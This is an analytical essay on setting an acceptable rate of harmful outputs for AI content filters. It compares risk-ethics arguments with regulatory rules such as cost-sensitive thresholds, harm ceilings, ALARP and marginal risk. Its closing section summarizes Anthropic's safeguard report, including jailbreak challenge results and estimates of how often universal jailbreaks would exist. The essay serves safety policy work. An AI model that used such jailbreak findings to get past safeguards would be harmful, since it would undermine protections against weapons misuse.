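Once a company could use a filter that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, it can no longer defend the old filter's misses as necessary to avoid wrongful blocks. Its only remaining defence is the cost of the new filter. This is a reason to call most remaining harm tolerable for now, and to expect the level of harm to fall.

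### Trading serious harm for convenience

With many wrongful blocks, the user loses only a minute or two rephrasing the request. One might reasonably think that no number of lost minutes could justify a death.

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends the related view that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. Keating bases this priority on autonomy rather than well-being, because serious physical injury damages a person's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. American safety rules often require more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would support, and Keating thinks this can be reasonable.

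Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends weighing harms against each other, even deaths against headaches. The main example is the speed limit. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and the benefit of driving faster is convenience. Yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose that limit. Those who do would have to explain why the limit shouldn't be 40 or 30, or why people should have private cars at all.

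Norcross also argues in steps that one death is less bad than some enormous number of mild headaches. One death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations, which is less bad than a still larger number of somewhat lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. The conclusion follows if every step is right and "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next.

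In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross reaches a similar result from small risks. He argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would kill five people on average. He also holds that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a moderate headache for a day, so one death is better than five million such headaches.

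One objection is that a government with a high speed limit merely lets people die, whereas an AI company's own product writes the harmful answer. Norcross argues that even if killing is worse than letting die, it can only be finitely worse, because otherwise killing one person would be worse than letting everyone die.

It is hard to reject all trades between lives and convenience without also rejecting most road traffic. But Norcross's arguments don't settle how much convenience would justify a given risk of death. Someone who shares Keating's priority on avoiding harm could still demand an enormous gain in convenience before accepting even a slight risk. And some wrongful blocks do far worse than inconvenience people. If a filter blocks an answer about the symptoms of an overdose, someone could die as a result, so a priority on avoiding harm gives reasons both for and against blocking.

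### People who never agreed to the risk

Drivers benefit from the roads that endanger them, but a woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the image generator. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) calls something a risk for those who decide to take it and a danger for those who are subjected to it. In these terms, deploying the generator is a risk for the company and a danger for the woman.

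One response is that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* explains why this right is hard to define. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person wrongs that person even if the gun doesn't fire. But a man who makes toast also puts his neighbour at risk, because the toaster might start a fire, and making toast doesn't violate anyone's rights.

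Smith describes two problems with saying that only risks above some limit, such as 1 in 500,000, violate the right. The first is that a risk below the limit can still wrong someone. Suppose the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The risk is 1 in 600,000, yet he still wrongs the sleeper. The second is that a limit rewards people for spreading a risk. Someone who dumps a toxic chemical in a shared pond might give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while dumping it in a river might give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. Each risk along the river is below the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63%.

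A large AI service, like the factory owner on the river, can harm some people even if it exposes each person to only a tiny risk. If 100 million women each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of appearing in a sexual fake made by the service, about 100 would become victims each year. The company could truthfully tell each woman that her risk was tiny, but this would be a poor defence of the 100 fakes.

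McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, holds that imposing even the smallest risk on someone infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can outweigh that right. For example, a dying person may take medicine from someone else's large stock without asking. Smith objects that this view trivializes rights, because wanting toast would then be enough to outweigh a right.

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and argues that greater total benefit is not enough to override it. Suppose only one repairman can fix a gas leak in a factory, and he would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

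Requiring every risk to benefit each person it endangers would go too far the other way, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit the people it puts at risk. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may drive near my home if I may drive near yours, and I may live near a factory that makes your medicine if you live near one that makes mine. But such a system could give one class nearly all the dangerous jobs in return for a slight gain. Hansson's final rule is that a person may be put at risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

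The woman in the fake nude might benefit from AI in other ways, such as translation or medical research. But it is much less clear that the system is fair if women bear most of the risk of sexual fakes and other people get most of the enjoyment from the image generator. The company could make it fairer by restricting the feature, removing fakes quickly and paying victims. However, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory which judges a practice by everyone's prospects beforehand can't explain why the practice's eventual victims should receive compensation.

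Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, rejects such theories and defends weighing. Contractualists judge a principle by whether any individual could reasonably reject it, without adding up small benefits to many people. Fried argues that this fails for ordinary risky activities. If people judge principles before they know who will be hurt, each will usually choose the one with the best expected result, which is roughly what adding up would recommend. If they know who will be hurt, the victim will reject any principle that permits the risk, and almost no activity will be permissible.

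Fried's argument works well for harms that could happen to any user, such as wrong advice about a drug. But it depends on risks and benefits being spread fairly evenly, and Fried acknowledges exceptions. Sexual fakes seem to be one. For harms that fall mainly on people outside the conversation, a company needs to show that the total benefits outweigh the harms and also meet Hansson's condition of fairness.

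### Four cases

The argument for accepting some remaining harm is strongest for crude insults. Suppose a user asks for a rude birthday poem and the chatbot goes too far. The harm is small, the user can close the window, and a stricter filter would block jokes, novels and complaints that quote abuse. A few such misses are acceptable, and the company could reasonably spend its effort elsewhere. This changes if someone uses the chatbot to write hundreds of insults and sends them to a colleague, who is harmed and gets no benefit.

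Almost every step of the argument is weaker for a sexual fake of a real person. The company loses little by withholding the feature, most wrongful blocks only inconvenience users, and the victim has agreed to nothing. Not knowing in advance who the victims will be doesn't make the harm more acceptable. Norcross points out that a law to execute two people picked at random would be no better than a law naming them. Some fakes will still get through, perhaps because the filter misclassifies a real person as an invented one. Those misses are at most tolerable, and only if the company has already restricted the feature and acts quickly when a victim complains.

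Advice on self-harm to a teenager is harder because both errors can be deadly. OpenAI prohibits using its services to show minors graphic self-harm content (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, 2025). A filter that misses a dangerous answer might give a 15-year-old a method, while one that wrongly blocks a safe answer might cut off a 15-year-old who was asking for help for the first time. Suppose a stricter filter prevents ten dangerous answers but gives 5,000 other teenagers a bare refusal. It does more harm than good if a bare refusal is, on average, more than 1/500 as harmful as a dangerous answer.

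The company can change this calculation by responding differently to a flag. If those 5,000 teenagers get a kind answer with a helpline number, a false flag does much less harm, and the company can set a far lower threshold. Hu and colleagues also advise having people oversee the rewriting of answers on subjects like this. Even then, no one should call a dangerous answer to a child acceptable, but a system could be acceptable if such answers are as rare as the company can make them without denying other children help.

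Harms and benefits are hard to weigh when a filter might miss detailed help with a mass-casualty weapon, because the probability of an attack is a guess. Suppose each miss has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths per miss, which seems comparable to many ordinary risks. If the true chance is 100 times higher, the expected toll is ten deaths per miss.

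Hansson also cautions that averages are a less reliable guide to rare catastrophes than to car safety. Car accidents are so common that if a seat-belt law lowers expected deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will in fact survive each year. Rare catastrophes don't even out in this way, and the actual toll from the weapon would be either zero or 100,000 deaths.

HSE also recognises that some risks are so great, or their outcomes so unacceptable, that regulators must refuse them altogether. An AI company could do something similar by keeping the capability from the public and offering it only to vetted scientists. This can still do harm, because biologists who are wrongly blocked may find a treatment later or not at all. But if the company can't make the remaining chance of a catastrophe very small, that harm is not enough to justify a release.

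### What zero tolerance means for CSAM

Companies often say they have zero tolerance for CSAM. This can mean that the rules allow no exceptions, that the company responds to every case it finds, or that no such material ever gets through. A company can promise the first and largely deliver the second, but it can't honestly promise that nothing will get through.

A company can prohibit something completely and still fail to detect some of it. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, prohibits all CSAM, including material that is only partly AI-generated. OpenAI said that it reported every instance, including requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately banned the accounts involved. In the same statement, it acknowledged that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof".

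A company can also change how it responds to each case without changing what its rules allow. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings with 24-hour pauses, and some users who now get these would apparently have been banned immediately under the 2025 statement. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI developed the approach with advice from child-protection groups, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. A person who gets a warning and a route to specialist help might stop before abusing anyone, while someone who is only banned might look elsewhere. Evidence is needed to show whether the approach works that way, but trying it doesn't mean that OpenAI now permits the material.

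A rate of zero would also be almost impossible to verify. For other harms, companies pay testers to try to produce forbidden outputs. OpenAI explains that testing models this way with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the US because creating or possessing the material is a crime. It has supported a New York bill that would give companies legal protection for responsible work on detection and prevention. Until the law allows more testing, a company that reports no failures may not have been able to look for them.

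Even a company that bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM) outright therefore has to weigh harms against benefits when it enforces the ban. Fried observes that society loses nothing it values by forbidding conduct with no social benefit, but that every rule catches some conduct it shouldn't and misses some it should catch, and that enforcement burdens everyone. CSAM has no benefit to weigh against its harm, but a filter set to miss none of it would also flag a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath, which does have value. The company has to choose a threshold for the filter, even though it would never choose to permit a single abusive image.

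Zero can still be a useful goal. Sweden's road safety policy, Vision Zero, aims in the long term for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* bases this aim on an ethical standpoint and notes that people already expect no accidental deaths in rail and air transport. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, report that the most common criticism is that such a goal is irrational. *Rational Policy Goals* finds several problems with the goal but concludes that it is rational because it guides action. Soon after Parliament adopted the goal in 1997, Sweden added an interim target of at least halving road deaths by 2007.

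A company could set interim targets for CSAM in the same way, such as closing the racial gap in recall that OpenAI reported for its classifier.

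## Rules for setting the acceptable level

A company that accepts some misses still has to decide how many to allow. Researchers and regulators have proposed at least six rules for deciding, and most of them are older than generative AI. Different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same filter.

### Weighing the two errors

A company can compare what it expects to lose by blocking an output with what it expects to lose by showing it. Let p be the probability that the output is harmful, C_block the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking does damage only if the output is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Showing the output does damage only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

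p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

This is a standard result in cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors that are not equally serious. Elkan (2001) derives a general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the company should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most of the outputs it blocks may then be harmless. Elkan gives the example that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even if the payment is probably legitimate.

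The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio affects the decision. But the company must measure both from the same starting point. Elkan criticises a published table of costs for bank loans because it counts rejecting a good customer as a loss of 1 and rejecting a bad customer as a loss of 0, although the bank's cash is the same either way. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it counted a useful answer as a gain when shown and again as a loss when blocked.

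The rule also requires real probabilities, and classifier scores often aren't real probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives scores too close to 0 or 1, though it tends to rank items in the right order. The remedy is to find the threshold by experiment. Suppose a company wants to block outputs with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If people check outputs that score around 0.7 and find that 1% are harmful, the threshold is 0.7.

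Scores are also misleading if harm is rarer in use than it was in training. Suppose a classifier was trained on examples of which half were harmful, and it gives an output a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that the output is harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful in use, the odds drop to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The company should show this output, because 0.09% is well below the 1% threshold, and should start blocking only at a score of about 0.99. Elkan's formula for this correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that harmful and harmless items each look the same as they did in training.

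Many people will object that nobody knows how the harm of a wrong refusal compares with the harm of a dangerous answer, such as how many refused homework answers are as bad as one set of suicide instructions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that people cannot quantify.

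Every blocking threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a wrongful block is, so a company can't avoid choosing one. A company that blocks outputs only when they are more likely than not to be harmful treats the two errors as equally bad. If it blocks outputs with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a wrongful block. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it. The company can also use a different ratio for each kind of harm, since some harms are worse than others, much as a bank loses more to fraud when the payment is larger.

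### A fixed ceiling for each kind of harm

A company could instead set a limit on exposure to each category of harm, with lower limits for worse harms. It would then have to stay within every limit, however many harmless outputs it had to block.

Other industries have limits like this, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

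A worse harm should have a lower ceiling, but how much lower is less obvious. One option is to lower it in proportion to severity. Suppose a company allows 5 insults per million requests and considers a set of suicide instructions 1,000 times as bad as an insult. Its ceiling for the instructions would be 5 per billion. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows about 180 sets of instructions a year, and few people would consider that strict. Proportional ceilings allow the same total harm from each category, but they don't establish whether that total is acceptable.

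The total harm allowed also depends on how many categories have their own limit. If a company splits violence into ten categories and gives each the limit that used to cover all violence, it allows ten times as much. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 in a million. Koessler and colleagues report that when the regulator combined them, it set the new limit at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of a system may contribute.

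Critics can fairly call such ceilings arbitrary. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but it is hard to see why one limit should be 100,000 times stricter. A ceiling also ignores the burden of complying with it, and in the Microsoft and Goodfire test a tiny change in the ceiling could mean losing hundreds of useful responses. Once a company is under the ceiling, the ceiling gives it no further reason to improve.

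One argument for ceilings is that a company that has to justify each decision separately will often find a justification. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. A ceiling also protects people whose injuries might otherwise be outweighed by small conveniences to many other people. It seems best suited to harms such as sexual fakes, where most wrongful blocks do little damage. For advice about self-harm, a ceiling on dangerous answers could push a company into refusing teenagers who need help, unless the company also limited those refusals.

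### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law considers the cost of compliance but favours safety. A company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the definition to a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner could decline a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

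A 2004 draft checklist published by an association of British pipeline operators, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), turns this into a formula. A company may decline a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A higher factor favours safety. Suppose a precaution costs £5 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. The company may decline it if the factor is 3 but not if it is 10.

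HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor and expects inspectors to judge each case. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A company can't rely on a calculation alone or use one to argue against established good practice. If checking images before showing them is good practice in the industry, a company could not use a calculation to justify skipping the check.

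Many industries combine ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") with upper and lower limits on risk. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to do more. Between the two, it must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, stifles innovation and makes people harmfully averse to risk. The complaint about vagueness is especially strong for AI filters, because the industry has little settled good practice and the choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 can decide whether a company must improve its filter. The best reply is that ALARP requires the company to justify its decision to stop reducing risk, and to justify it again whenever a better filter becomes cheap.

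A more serious problem is that much of the burden of a strict filter falls on users whose harmless requests it blocks. A factor of 10 could require these users to lose ten times as much as the filter saves others. A mine owner, by contrast, pays for safety measures and profits from the mine, so it seems fair to make the owner spend more than the measures are worth. It would be more reasonable to apply the high factor to the company's own expenses, such as computing and reviewers' pay, and a lower one to users' losses.

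Wrongly blocking an answer can be dangerous, for example when someone asks about an overdose. In such cases, a company should subtract that danger from the filter's safety benefit instead of adding it to the costs. The choice matters because HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* multiplies all the benefits by the disproportion factor before comparing them with the costs. With a factor of 10, the danger counts ten times as much if it is subtracted from the benefits as it would if it were added to the costs.

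### Counting only marginal risk

Some of what a filter stops would happen anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people assessing models anyone can download should look at marginal risk, which is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it

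Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An assessor identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor next looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

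They also applied the framework themselves. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. That judgement dates from February 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. But people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and others then needed little skill to use the adapted models.

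The framework doesn't set an acceptable level. Kapoor and colleagues say that it isn't a complete basis for release decisions because it doesn't weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit. A company therefore has to combine it with another rule. A company that weighs errors, for example, would count only the harmful images that a stricter filter prevents, excluding those that users would make elsewhere.

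Language models can give accurate information about dangerous germs that is also available on the internet. A filter that ignored this might block encyclopaedia facts without preventing any harm. Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually apply to the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They add that assessors should express the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

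Most of the criticism concerns what counts as "without the system". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a world without modern AI from one where the most dangerous models are already available. If companies use the second as their baseline, each new model can look safe while the total danger grows. Suppose each new image generator increases the number of fakes by 10%. After ten such increases, there are about 2.6 times as many fakes.

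*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging a new model's risk against that of existing models as a slippery slope. It argues against using every available model as a baseline, because some lack adequate safeguards. European transport regulators avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

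*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that a company can weaken its safeguards without adding much risk if a rival's equally capable model already has weaker ones. For deliberate misuse, the argument holds only if people with bad intentions know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If two chatbots sometimes assist suicide attempts, more people are exposed than if only one does, so a rival's bad filter doesn't justify weakening one's own.

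They also compare AI companies with asbestos mine operators. In their example, a worker spends time in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each operator could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

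*marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection about catastrophic risks. It argues that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only 3 to 10 times lower than the total. A commenter on the post doubts this arithmetic and gives an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, and without one of them it would still be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example makes marginal risk look worse as a standard, because a developer with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe could describe its contribution as 3.2 points.

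Marginal risk therefore seems useful for finding out whether a block prevents anything, and dangerous as a reason to copy the least careful company.

### Limits on expected harm

An exposure ceiling counts harmful outputs, but people care about the damage that follows. Koessler and colleagues propose limits on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. They call these risk thresholds, though they have nothing to do with a classifier's score. In the simplest version, a company multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity, adds up the results and compares the total with a limit:

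expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … ≤ limit

A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths each give an expected harm of one death. Regulators who worry more about large disasters can set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

If a company sets the acceptable level by expected harm, it can compare different dangers, such as a cyberattack and a biological weapon, by their expected deaths or economic damage. It can then spend its safety budget where it will prevent the most harm. Rules based on what a model can do are easier to test, but a dangerous ability may cause little harm if criminals can't get access to the model or society has good defences.

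The estimates are very unreliable, which Koessler and colleagues consider the main argument against their own proposal. AI companies have little data on past disasters, and although they know how people use their models, governments know more about terrorists. A limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

A regulator could reduce that incentive by dividing the calculation among separate assessors. For a biological attack, five people might each estimate how AI changes the attacker's chances at one step: forming a plan, acquiring a germ, growing it, preparing it for use or releasing it. No single assessor could easily steer the final number. But errors can still multiply, so if all five estimates are twice as high as they should be, the result is 32 times too high.

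For now, Koessler and colleagues want these limits to inform decisions without settling them. A company that crosses a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They also suggest using the limits to decide which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards. A company could similarly work backwards from a limit on injuries to a target for how many harmful outputs its filter misses.

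Later work has tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then estimates how much the models add. *CENTRY* defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm and updates its estimate as it observes the system in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks, among other things, whether companies state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, and gives low scores overall. Ziosi and colleagues still list tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem.

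The approach may work better for common harms than for catastrophes. A company whose filter missed thousands of sexual deepfakes could find out what happened to some of the people depicted, but nobody can run a similar study of AI-assisted pandemics.

### What people already accept

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly chosen risk limits by looking at risks people already run, copying other industries or doing a cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many use a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death.

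The idea of learning from existing risks goes back to Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk*, which compared the benefits of technologies with the accidental deaths they caused. Starr argued that society had found acceptable balances between the two through trial, error and correction. If that is right, a regulator can estimate the acceptable level of risk from records of what people do.

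But people often put up with a risk because they have no alternative or, like many ChatGPT users, don't know about it. Past behaviour also can't show what people would accept from a product that has existed for only a few years.

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered the current risks unacceptably high. This conflicts with Starr's view that society had already settled on acceptable levels, though 76 members of one organisation can't represent a whole country. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

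Recent surveys on AI find similarly demanding standards. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) gives the sample as 933 people and puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. Expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, which would be about 600,000 deaths a year. That figure is a forecast for AI in general, not a count of deaths, so it can't be used to grade a filter.

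People can also easily ask for aviation-level safety when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up. Someone might sincerely want it and still be furious when a chatbot refuses to discuss their medicine. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites evidence that perceived benefits influence people's acceptance of AI more than perceived risks do, so a survey that asks only about risk will probably make people seem stricter than they are.

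*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) used a more informative design. It asked people about a specific use, generative AI for legal disputes, and had them explain how they weighed the risks against the benefits. On five-point scales, they rated the risks an average of 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude, meaning they expected moderate harm to many people. A survey about filters could describe both kinds of error in the same way and ask people to choose between them.

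### One case under four rules

Suppose an image service shows 100 harmful images a day. A stricter setting would cut that to 50 but block another 20,000 harmless images a day.

If the company weighs the errors, it should compare the 20,000 additional wrongful blocks with the 50 harmful images prevented, which is 400 wrongful blocks for each harmful image. It should adopt the stricter setting if one harmful image is worse than 400 wrongful blocks. The formula gives the same answer. With a ratio of 400, the company should block images whose probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 401, or about 0.25%. The stricter setting blocks 20,050 more images, of which 50 are harmful, and that is the same proportion.

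Under ALARP with a factor of 10, the company may refuse the change only if the wrongful blocks do more than ten times the damage the prevented images would have done. This lowers the break-even point from 400 to 40.

Suppose users would make 80% of the prevented images with other tools. The stricter setting then keeps only 10 harmful images a day from being made, and the company blocks 2,000 harmless images for each one. If the company weighs errors and counts only marginal risk, it should adopt the stricter setting only if one harmful image is worse than 2,000 wrongful blocks.

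With a ceiling of 75 harmful images a day, the company has to switch from the current setting, which exceeds the limit, to the stricter one, which meets it. It has to do so whatever the drawbacks of the stricter setting, so it doesn't compare the errors.

| Rule | Adopt the stricter setting if one harmful image is worse than |
|---|---|
| Weigh the errors | 400 wrongful blocks |
| ALARP, factor of 2 | 200 wrongful blocks |
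| ALARP, factor of 10 | 40 wrongful blocks |
| Weigh the errors, marginal risk only | 2,000 wrongful blocks |
| ALARP, factor of 10, marginal risk only | 200 wrongful blocks |
| Ceiling of 75 a day | No comparison needed |

If each block wastes a minute of someone's time, 40 blocks waste 40 minutes, 400 waste almost seven hours and 2,000 waste more than 33 hours, spread over many people. Most people would probably accept seven hours of such inconvenience to spare someone a sexual fake, but not to prevent a tasteless cartoon. So the stricter setting is easy to justify under most of these rules if the images are sexual fakes of real people, but hard to justify by weighing errors if they are mostly cartoons.

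What the ceiling requires also depends on which images the company counts. If users would make 80 of the 100 daily images elsewhere, the service adds only 20 a day. A company allowed to count only this marginal risk against the ceiling could then leave its filter unchanged.

Suppose the company also has an intermediate setting that prevents 35 harmful images a day and adds 5,000 wrongful blocks, or about 143 for each image prevented. Moving from that to the strictest setting prevents only 15 more images and adds another 15,000 blocks, or 1,000 for each. If one harmful image is as bad as 500 wrongful blocks, the intermediate setting is best, although the strictest one is also better than the current setting. The intermediate setting leaves 65 harmful images a day, so it meets the ceiling of 75 with a quarter of the extra blocks that the strictest setting adds.

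### What the other two rules would need to know

To apply a limit on expected harm, the company would have to know both the number of harmful images and what happens to the people in them. Suppose the limit is 200 serious psychological injuries a year. If 1 in 100 of the images causes such an injury, the current setting causes 365 a year and the stricter one about 183, so the company has to switch to the stricter one. If 1 in 300 does, the current setting causes about 122 a year and is already within the limit. If 1 in 50 does, even the stricter setting causes 365, which is over the limit. The company would need to follow up a good sample of cases to know which figure is closest, and the injuries might depend heavily on whether the images spread.

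To set the level by what people accept, the company would need answers from people who understood that a filter can both miss harmful images and block harmless ones. Nearly everyone will object to both errors, so a useful survey would ask whether people would accept 400 blocked holiday photos to prevent one sexual fake of a stranger. It would also need to include enough people who are likely to be depicted. If teenage girls would accept 5,000 blocks and middle-aged men only 50, averaging their answers would hide the most important disagreement.

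### Which disagreements are about facts?

Suppose two managers agree that one harmful image is as bad as 500 wrongful blocks. One supports the stricter setting because they think blocked users give up, which would mean 400 wrongful blocks for each harmful image prevented. The other opposes it because they think 80% of blocked users make the image with another tool, which would mean 2,000. They disagree about what share of the blocked images would be made elsewhere, which the company could try to measure by asking users or tracking fakes on other sites. The stricter setting is worthwhile if that share is below 20%. The surge in Grok images suggests that the share can be well below 100%, because tools for making sexual fakes existed long before Grok made it so easy.

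Suppose both managers accept the 80% figure, but one thinks a harmful image is as bad as 3,000 blocks. If they also agree on what the images do to the people depicted, their disagreement is about values. Better measurement might narrow the gap by showing that victims suffer more or less than one manager assumed, but it can't determine how much inconvenience to strangers is justified to spare one victim.

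Choosing an ALARP factor is also mostly a value judgement, because it reflects how far to favour safety when the costs and benefits are close. So is deciding to have a ceiling that no amount of inconvenience can override, but whether a particular filter can meet that ceiling is a question of fact.

Disputes about marginal risk concern responsibility as well as facts. Researchers can estimate how many images users would make elsewhere, but that doesn't settle whether a company may subtract those images from its own total. If five services each show 100 fakes a day and each assumes that users would make 80% of them elsewhere, each will take responsibility for only 20, or 100 of the 500 fakes they show together. The 80% estimate might be correct if one service tightened its filters alone, but far too high if all five did. Even if it were correct in both cases, the asbestos example gives a reason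 to hold each service responsible for all 100 fakes it made.

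## Who sets the level

Deciding how many harmful outputs a filter may miss involves value judgements, so it matters who decides. AI companies currently make most of these decisions. The main laws in Europe and the United States restrict these companies but do not set a maximum rate of harmful outputs.

### How Anthropic argued that its filters sufficed

In 2025, Anthropic's own policy required its most capable model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that Constitutional Classifiers and several supporting measures met this standard.

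Anthropic declined to set a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate one. Instead, it committed to identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and to putting significant obstacles in their way. It rejected a standard of 100% effectiveness as out of proportion to the benefits. It counted only marginal risk, measured against a fixed baseline of what attackers could do with 2023 tools.

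The argument depends on Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks that anyone could find online. It had three main kinds of evidence that these would be rare. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier filter on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The version Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3% of a set of strong attacks from earlier testing. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took less than three hours to build and evaluate, but it also flagged more harmless biology questions.

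Anthropic concluded that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, or up to 73 days a year. If those days were scattered, someone who needed weeks of help would struggle to get it, but 73 consecutive days might be long enough for much of a weapons project.

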